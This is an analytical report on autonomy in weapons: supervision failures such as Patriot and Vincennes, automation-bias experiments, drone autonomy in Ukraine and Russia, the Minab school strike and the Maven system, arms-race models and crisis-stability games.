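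SIPRI's count omits guided missiles and secret systems, which lowers the total. SIPRI left out guided missiles because surveying them would have required a separate study, but it does describe Britain's Brimstone missile. Users can assign Brimstone an area to search for armoured vehicles instead of a particular target, in which case nobody approves the attack after launch.

### Two failures of supervision

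In two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of human and machine failures. It began when an automated decision aid misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. The electronic system for identifying friends and enemies should have exposed the mistake but also failed. People did not stop the attacks because the army's established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

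The identification system has a weakness that makes such a chain more likely. It sends out a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer, so it can positively identify only friends, as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter or the wrong code, so a crew that treats silence as confirmation of the computer's warning has not really checked it.

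A high accuracy figure can also mislead crews. Suppose that software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, and that allied aircraft pass the batteries using it 20,000 times during a campaign. It will raise about two false alarms. If the enemy fires eight missiles and the software detects them all, about one alarm in five will be false, even though the software has classified about 99.99 percent of the objects correctly. If the enemy fires fewer missiles, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

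Unlike the people in Iraq who went along with a machine's error, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct information from their ship's Aegis system. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. But the officers, who were under stress and already believed they faced an attack, thought it was a warplane descending towards them.

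CNAS blames the Vincennes disaster on cognitive overload, since the crew was also dealing with gunboats and enemy aircraft, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. Boulanin and Verbruggen take it as evidence that supervision can cause errors if training is poor or the display is too complicated for an emergency. Both explanations are plausible, but the second fits the facts better because Aegis already had the information that could have saved the airliner. More processing would have helped only if it had changed what the officers noticed or believed.

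These cases show why soldiers themselves might want to limit autonomy. Sauer observes that armed forces have a reason to keep a person in the decision because machines could kill their own side, and do so faster than people could. The cases do not show how often supervision fails. That would require knowing how many times crews correctly overruled or correctly trusted a system, and such events rarely lead to an inquiry.

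### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate in accidents. Horowitz and Kahn write that most earlier experiments used small samples from the United States and rarely involved military tasks. For their larger study, they recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. They registered their hypotheses before running the study.

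Horowitz and Kahn looked for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. They found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on people's general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task, and the description of the adviser's competence.

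This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a soldier's judgement worse, by replacing suspicion with unearned confidence. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than training anyone, and people who have picked up a little about AI may differ from others in many ways. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real operations, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That is reasonable for a simple recognition task, but less convincing for a Patriot crew, who have spent months with one machine and may have seconds to act. Earlier research suggests that time pressure increases automation bias, so a survey answered at home may understate the problem.

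Self-confidence also seems to affect whether people accept an AI's advice. In a 2022 experiment by Chong and colleagues, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, it was the strongest influence. People often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes, so they kept relying on it even when it performed badly. Very confident people instead dismissed good advice, which is close to what happened on the Vincennes.

### Weapons that armed forces gave up

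In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for ships. The crew fired it in the direction of an enemy ship at an estimated distance. If the missile found nothing when it arrived, it flew a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached since the launch. That area can be large. If a missile flies at 900 km/h towards a ship 450 km away, it arrives after half an hour. A ship that makes 55 km/h could by then be up to 27.5 km away in any direction, so the missile has to search:

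π × 27.5² ≈ 2,400 square kilometres

Doubling the distance to the target would double the flight time and quadruple the area.

The Navy never used the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s. Neither CNAS nor Scharre and Horowitz give a reason, so the competing explanations have to be judged by how well they fit the facts.

- Identification. A merchant ship or a neutral warship might be the first thing the missile finds in 2,400 square kilometres of sea. This is a serious flaw, but it was there when the Navy bought the weapon, so it does not explain the timing.
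- Doctrine. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and with it went the main fleet that the Navy expected to attack at long range. This fits the timing best.
- Cost. Military budgets fell after the Cold War, which gave the Navy a reason to drop weapons it had little use for.
- Ethics. Officers may have disliked the idea of a missile choosing its own target, but the organised campaign against such weapons began about two decades later.

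The most likely explanation is that the Navy lost its main reason for accepting the risk of hitting the wrong ship. This is an inference, and citing the missile as a case of moral restraint goes well beyond the evidence.

The evidence is better for LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that the Air Force developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. CNAS reports that it passed its tests, but that Pentagon leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have allowed human supervision but raised costs and added a vulnerability. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention technical problems, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting, and say the Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times. Germany and Britain dropped similar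 projects. Concern about control clearly mattered here, though it was also a practical worry about accidents.

All of these were decisions by one government about its own weapons. No rival promised anything in return, and no government was bound to keep to its decision. Active protection for tanks shows how such caution can fade. The United States pioneered the technology but had not formally fielded it by 2017, partly because the explosive rounds could hurt civilians and friendly troops. By then anti-tank missiles had spread and Russian activity in Eastern Europe was causing alarm, so the US military was speeding up plans to buy the systems. The United States was also developing a new anti-ship missile, the LRASM, with some ability to select targets.

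### How the predictions fare

The service record strongly supports the prediction that armed forces would automate most where they had the least time to react. Most weapons that can attack without human help are defences against missiles and rockets, and their crews generally save the automatic mode for emergencies. The main exception is the Harpy, a disposable drone that attacks radars. It does not need split-second reactions to hit a radar that has been in place for days, but it can wait for hours near enemy defences, where a pilot would be in danger.

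Up to 2017 there was little sign of one person supervising many weapons. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly needed at least two people per robot, an operator and a commander. Losing the link to an operator did not always lead to more autonomy either. Israel's Trophy protection system apparently shuts down if it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator. In 2005 the US Joint Forces Command suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm within 20 years. Twelve years later that still looked far off, at least for weapons that attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no unmanned aircraft in service that could act as a "loyal wingman" to a piloted one.

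The Patriot cases suggest that tight limits alone are not enough to prevent accidents. The batteries fired at a narrow class of targets, under supervision and from known positions, and still killed allied aircrew. But those limits controlled the weapon much better than its surroundings, where many friendly aircraft were flying. A Phalanx crew on the open sea can often keep friendly aircraft away. Measuring how much difference this makes would require accident rates for both weapons.

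Adams's claim that armed forces probably could not avoid handing over control has held up worst. The United States built or tested weapons that searched for their own targets, then withdrew one and cancelled another. But it had no naval rival of comparable strength and faced little jamming when it made those decisions, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do in a war it might lose.

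## Drones and targeting networks in current wars

As far as public evidence shows, people still chose the targets of most attacks in the wars in Ukraine and Iran in 2026. Software handled many of the steps before and after that choice, and some drone makers and officials say that drones have already attacked without a person choosing the target.

The first widely reported case of a possible autonomous drone attack was in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating convoys in 2020 using drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel described the weapon as able to attack without a data connection to its operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or whether any of the drones was operating autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone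 cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The episode is decent evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode had reached a battlefield, though it does little to show that the weapon chose a target there.

### Finishing an attack without a radio link

Pilots fly most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because jammers stand close to valuable targets and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance, meaning software that steers the last stretch, gets round this problem roughly as follows:

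1. The pilot flies towards a vehicle that someone has spotted, and marks it on the screen.
2. The drone's computer stores the pattern inside the marked box and looks for the closest match in each new video frame.
3. It measures how far the box has drifted from the point the drone is heading for, and steers to close the gap.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the computer keeps tracking and steering until the drone hits.

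Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 1 km from a jammer beside its target. It needs another 50 seconds to arrive. If the target is a truck moving at 10 metres per second, it will have gone 500 metres by then, so a drone that held its course would miss.

A person has selected the truck, so this drone is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. It is more like the homing torpedoes of 1943. But for those 50 seconds nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside, and the software may lose the truck behind smoke and then follow a similar vehicle. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes systems that work this way and argues that they are closer to full autonomy than most policymakers have wanted to admit.

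Jamming also blocks satellite navigation. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, which summarises a Ukrainian defence ministry statement from August 2026, explains that drones can navigate without it by matching the terrain and landmarks below them to stored data. The ministry wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front. Its online marketplace offered units 46 such products, including modules for recognising targets and for steering the drone automatically on its final approach. This figure comes from a government promoting its own arms industry, and it does not show how many attacks used these products.

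### Drones that search for their own targets

Unlike tracking software, recognition software proposes targets that nobody has marked. The Radio Svoboda journalist Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes praise for software that picks out a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it. The claim is plausible for vehicles. At that distance, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 30-degree view covers about 28 centimetres per pixel, so a six-metre truck is about 21 pixels long. A person half a metre wide takes up about two pixels, far too few to tell a rifle from a spade.

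Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether the pilot confirms the target the software has found, and press descriptions are often unclear about this. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, describes Ukrainian drones that can recognise dozens of categories of military object. The operator sets parameters before launch and the system then helps to find and classify targets, but it is unclear whether anyone approves each specific target.

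The most explicit Ukrainian claim comes from the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no video feed and no way to intervene. He said they flew towards the front, then switched to a mode that searched a defined area. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that people later flew other drones over the area and found the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. The outlet, which has links to the Ukrainian government, calls this the only evidence that soldiers have died in such an attack.

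Kokhanovskyy's account is thin evidence. He has a commercial interest in the technology, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he spoke at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras, and at a busy front something else could have hit the truck. Still, the claim is modest in some ways, which may make it less likely that the company invented it. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the company has not repeated the trial.

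Ukraine's official position on autonomous weapons is unclear. UNITED24 Media writes that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the last stage of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, needs a human only at the last step, which Small Wars Journal (2026) qualifies with "For now." If all 64 interceptors needed five seconds of attention within the same minute, the battery would need six operators, and with only one, approval would be close to a formality. Andrew Hoskins, an Edinburgh professor, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine.

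Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, searched for and selected targets by itself. The agency identified the drone's processor as an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese computer board. Such a processor can run recognition software, but it is much harder to establish afterwards what the software did in a given attack.

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, summarises a later investigation by the Ukrainian technology site AIN.UA and the intelligence firm Molfar. They found that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023, and that some designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. The systems run on hobbyist hardware, such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100, which is cheap enough to fit in every drone.

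Russia used drones with autonomous guidance against Kyiv on 2 December 2026, according to the same investigation. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reported 35 jet-powered drones and ten deaths in that daytime attack. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate camera guidance, with residents' videos showing where the drones land. The timing fits this explanation, because daylight suits cameras and these drones are otherwise more effective at night. But Luzghin also thinks Russia intends to frighten people, which would explain the timing equally well. A drone that recognises a building from a stored picture is still attacking a target that a planner chose.

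Some of the damage may have been to buildings that neither a person nor a program selected. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) reports the view of Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelenskyy, that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. A drone may lose its way and hit the nearest block of flats, so an investigator who finds one in an apartment can't conclude that its software misidentified the apartment as a target.

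### What the wartime figures measure

Several impressive numbers circulate, and most of them measure something other than autonomous attack:

- Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gave this figure, which Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports. It covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers to the end.
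- AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026. This is also a Ukrainian claim, which InternetUA repeats from the Financial Times. If the total number of strikes stayed constant, a rise from 0.5% to 5% of them would be tenfold, and so would one from 5% to 50%. Assistance can also mean only navigation.
- Interceptor drones succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance, and make nearly 30% of aerial kills. UNITED24 Media gives both numbers in a photo caption. The first is a maximum, with no unit or period attached. Aircraft also stand out against the sky much better than soldiers do against a treeline.

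Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate its own AI, to attract investors, and Russia's, to support its requests for air defences. Failed trials rarely reach the press. The trend towards autonomy still seems clear, because the evidence for it does not rest on any one claim. The Ukrainian ministry is buying guidance modules in quantity, and investigators keep describing Russian drones with onboard computers that a purely piloted drone would not need. The extent of that autonomy is less certain. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that both armies were using semi-autonomous drones and that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous ones had "not yet arrived". McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years.

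### The Minab strike

The use of a targeting network is better documented in the American air campaign against Iran. On the campaign's first day, 28 February 2026, a US missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Wan, Tefera and colleagues give a total of 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*.

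The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the US company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Maven helped the Pentagon identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, users plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude and that the two together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

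There is good evidence that outdated data played a part. The school building once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that satellite images show the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given bright paint and playgrounds, but that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. A preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence.

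The evidence that human review failed comes mostly from anonymous officials, though their accounts are consistent. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it because military systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets, bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the target-development platform contained alerts to recheck the information.

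If that is right, people overrode a computer's correct warning, which is the reverse of automation bias. A faster network did not help because one system lacked the useful fact and commanders ignored the alert in another.

Accounts of what the AI contributed differ more:

- Software selected the school by mistake. The evidence for this is weak. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Semafor's sources also blame people. Officials who depend on the software have some reason to clear it, however.
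- Maven passed on the old label. Wan and colleagues present this as the likely cause and credit a Military Times investigation. But the drone maker whom Military Times quoted had no inside knowledge and blamed a strike on given coordinates, not the AI. Former officials did tell Semafor that people had fed Maven stale data. This version is plausible, but no published official finding confirms it.
- The pace of AI-assisted planning left too little time for checks. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes this argument. It fits the reported rush, but testing it would require knowing how carefully planners checked similar targets before they had Maven.

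American forces made deadly targeting mistakes before such software was common. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians. The scale of the work does matter. If comparing old and new images takes two hours per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or ten eight-hour days for 25 analysts. The Pentagon could have found those analysts. The school had stood in the same place for years, so nothing about the target itself required speed, and the missile-defence argument for automation does not apply.

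More may become known if the Pentagon releases its findings. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly submitted a report in April, but Congress had not seen it by July. Cohen's sources also say that the Pentagon never ordered the usual full intelligence review. A US official disputes the criticism and says that the inquiry replaced that review. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). That judgement concerns the attackers' duties, regardless of whether the error began with a person or a program. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

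### Lost links and working links

Jamming has done more than networking to make attack drones autonomous. Terminal guidance and navigation by landmarks both replace a signal that the enemy has jammed. A shortage of soldiers also gives Ukraine a reason to want drones that need less of a pilot's time. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukrainian front-line units often had 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 km of front. But an army with plenty of pilots would still need terminal guidance wherever jamming is heavy.

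Armies can sometimes counter jamming without handing the decision to strike over to the drone. Both armies also fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it suits only some missions.

Connection has mattered more at headquarters. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders waited hours or even days because dozens of systems could not share information quickly, and that Palantir's software shortened the delay. InternetUA reports that the time from detecting an object to a possible attack was about 20 minutes early in the war, and that some stages now take less than two. As Adams expected, working links brought in more information than staff could process, and armies turned to software to handle it. This has probably been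 the larger change, measured by the number of decisions software now influences, though a person still approves the attack.

Video that reaches headquarters over a working link can help train the AI that later drones use to choose targets when their own links fail. Fedorov said in May 2026 that Ukraine's partners could train their AI models on real data from the war.

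## Arms race models and wargames

Adams expected armed forces to hand over control even if they did not want to, because their rivals would do the same. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

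Jamming and a shortage of soldiers push armies toward autonomy, as rivalry does, so current wars can't show how much rivalry matters on its own. Theorists try to isolate its effect with equations, and analysts act out crises in wargames.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pioneer of weather forecasting, described an arms race between two states with a pair of equations:

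dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, usually measured by spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The other terms are:

- k and l, the reaction rates, or how strongly each state responds to the other's arms.
- a and b, the fatigue rates, or how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each state back.
- g and h, the grievances, or how fast each state would arm even if neither had any weapons yet. Goodwill makes them negative.

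Suppose the first state adds one unit of arms. The second state keeps arming until fatigue cancels its reaction, by which time y has risen by l/b. The first state responds to that with a further rise of (k/a) × (l/b). Each full round therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. The increases die away if this fraction is below one, so the race is stable if:

ab > kl

The standard method for linear equations gives the same result. Disturbances grow or fade as e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Since a + b is positive, they all fade only if ab − kl is positive too. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the level at which a stable race settles:

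x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

If a, b, g and h are all 1 and both reaction rates are 0.9, each state settles at 1.9 / 0.19 = 10. With reaction rates of 1.1, kl is 1.21 and the race grows without limit. Starting from zero, each state's arms would develop like this:

| Time | Reaction rates of 0.9 | Reaction rates of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

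At first the two races look almost the same, so a few years of data may not reveal which kind is under way.

For autonomy, x could stand for how much of an attack a state leaves to machines. Fatigue (a) would then include the fear of hitting friendly forces, and grievance (g) would include needs that don't depend on the rival's autonomy, such as coping with jamming. Even if the state doesn't react to its rival at all (k = 0), x settles at g/a. An army facing heavy jamming would automate even if it did not fear enemy autonomous weapons, so a treaty that removed only that fear would leave much of the demand for autonomy in place.

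The model has a weak empirical record. Richardson fitted it to the budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War, and the fit was nearly perfect, but it rested on four data points. Fitting the equations to American and Soviet budgets in the Cold War gave mixed results. A state's own budget from the year before often predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did. Two states may also raise spending together for a shared reason, such as economic growth, and in the data this looks like they are reacting to each other.

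The states in Richardson's model also respond mechanically at fixed rates, whereas real governments can see where a race is heading and negotiate, as the naval powers did between the world wars. Autonomy adds another problem. A state can count a rival's ships but can't see its software settings, so it reacts to a guess about y, the rival's level of arms, and may guess too high if it is frightened.

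### Is there an arms race in military AI?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their rivalry. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its defence budget.

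That figure is a share of the budget, but Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow fast. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. This amount includes buying drones as well as research, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure. If it were, spending would have grown by about 18 percent a year before inflation. The $13.4 billion is still little more than 1 percent of a total request of about $1 trillion.

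Figures for total military spending support Scharre's objection fairly well. SIPRI estimated that American military spending rose by 5.7 percent in real terms in 2024 and Chinese spending by 7 percent. Both increases are above the historical average but well below Wallace's threshold. Russian spending rose by 38 percent, but Russia was paying for a war.

Budgets may not reveal an arms race in autonomy, however. Fitting 100,000 drones with the $100 computers that guide some Russian models would cost $10 million, too little to stand out in a national budget. The spread of onboard guidance on both sides in Ukraine looks much more like a race, though it is unclear how far each army was responding to the other's autonomy rather than to jamming.

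Scharre still thinks the competition can do harm, and prefers to call it a security dilemma. He compares the pursuit of faster reactions to the evolution of predators and prey, in which both get faster and neither gains an advantage. He also fears that states will cut back on testing to field systems first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a rival, so the case shows that armed forces sometimes cut testing to save time, but not that competition leads them to do so.

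Scharre advises governments not to speak of an "AI arms race", because the phrase could prompt other states to rush. Whether such reassurance can work depends on what a state would gain by being the only one to field autonomous weapons.

### Two games about fielding autonomy

Suppose that two states each choose whether to field a type of autonomous weapon or hold back. The payoffs to one of them are:

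| | The other holds back | The other fields |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It fields | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. The expected payoffs are then:

- holding back: 3p
- fielding, if fielding alone pays 4: 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- fielding, if fielding alone pays 2: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

If the payoff for fielding alone is 4, fielding is better by 1 whatever the other state does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states field and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. If the payoff for fielding alone is 2, perhaps because the weapon is prone to accidents, the best choice depends on p, the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is better when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2. In this assurance game, neither state wants to field first, but each will field if it expects the other to.

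Reassurance doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back still does better by fielding the system. The payoffs have to change. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for fielding it alone, for example through sanctions, would turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

Repetition can also help. Suppose that the states choose every year, and that each holds back until the other fields and then fields for good. A state that fields first gets 4 once and 1 a year after that, instead of 3 every year. If it values next year's payoff at d times this year's, holding back is at least as good when:

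3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3

If the rival takes two years to notice instead of one, d must be at least 0.58. Slow detection therefore makes cheating attractive to states that would otherwise comply.

In the assurance game, diplomacy only has to raise p above one half. Open testing, advance notice, credible public commitments and verification of what each side has fielded could all do that. A state can even start by holding back alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma would only lower its payoff by 1.

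Governments disagree about the payoffs, which probably vary with the weapon. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, judges that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. If governments shared that view, they would be closer to the assurance game. Work's comments in 2016 also pointed that way. He said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where people were too slow, but might have to reconsider if a competitor went further. However, officials have reason to blame their rivals whichever game they are in. A swarm that could start a war by mistake seems closer to the assurance game, while a drone that keeps working under jamming seems closer to the prisoner's dilemma because its owner benefits whatever the enemy does.

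Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop wargame by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, about how drones and unmanned vessels should avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused or broke them.

The payoffs in these games are assumptions, so the games can't predict what states will do, but they can show what a government must believe for its policy to make sense. An official who says that rivals will field autonomous weapons whatever happens, and also that American restraint would persuade them not to, is making contradictory assumptions about the rivals' payoffs.

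### Pressure to strike first

A competition can be stable in peacetime but dangerous in a crisis. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) distinguishes arms races from crisis instability, which arises when weapons give each side a reason to attack quickly.

In one scenario, two swarms are deployed close together while their governments expect war. The control software must respond to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. If one program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, it could set off an exchange of fire that nobody ordered. Rivals can't test their programs against each other beforehand, so neither side knows how the two will interact.

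A simple inequality shows when waiting becomes unattractive. If a government expects to lose A by striking first and B by being struck first, and puts the probability of an enemy attack at q, it does better to strike when:

q > A / B

If a government would suffer losses of 90 by striking first and 100 by being attacked first, it should wait unless it is at least 90 percent sure of an attack. If striking first reduces its losses to 20, a 20 percent suspicion is enough to justify a strike. Altmann and Sauer think swarms would lower this threshold, because they can attack from many directions at once and are hard to stop. Swarms might also threaten command posts or nuclear forces.

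*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an important limit to this argument, which is that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that their forces would survive an attack. Forces that can retaliate after any attack keep A close to B. Altmann and Sauer themselves accept that swarms would not cause this kind of escalation against an opponent without swarms.

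They also argue that autonomous weapons would make deliberate attacks more tempting, because they are cheap and keep soldiers out of danger. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research organisation, partly supports this. Its game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. In one proposed scenario, robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention, which casts some doubt on the idea that sparing soldiers increases public support for war.

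### The flash crash as an analogy

Altmann and Sauer's main evidence for runaway interaction comes from commerce. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to the flash crash, a sudden collapse in American share prices. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon, though the sellers were not hostile to each other. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27 percent above the first's, so every round raised both prices. This is Richardson's unstable case, in which kl is greater than ab.

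Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) calls the military equivalent a "flash war". The analogy shows convincingly that programs which are sensible separately can behave wildly together. It is much weaker as a guide to how often this would happen between armed forces, for several reasons:

- Exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading if prices move too fast. In 2010 a pause of five seconds in one futures market was enough to help end the fall. No authority above rival states can impose such a pause, which makes war more dangerous than trading.
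- Share prices recovered most of their fall that afternoon, and exchanges cancelled some of the trades. Nobody can cancel the sinking of a ship.
- Trading programs deal with one another all day. Opposing weapons rarely interact in peacetime, and commanders can withhold permission to fire, so there are fewer chances for an accident.
- Weapons have to cross physical space. Two drone swarms that start 2 km apart and fly towards each other, each at 20 metres per second, have 50 seconds before they meet. At 10 km they have just over four minutes. Keeping them apart would act as a crude circuit breaker, though a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second would cover the same 10 km in ten seconds.

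Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit encounters between swarms, but they doubt that any state able to field swarms would accept the loss of capability. This suggests that they see the choice of whether to accept such limits as closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

A scare in spring 2026 developed much more slowly. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war", according to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), though that is one person's judgement. People passed on a false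 report and acted on it, with no split-second reaction. No autonomous weapon was involved, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the incident.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

In a wargame, people play the governments or commanders in an invented crisis and live with the results of their moves. RAND used one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to ask whether machine-speed decisions lead to machine-speed escalation. In its future setting, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. An account published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, gives the main moves:

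1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China simply watched.
3. On its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
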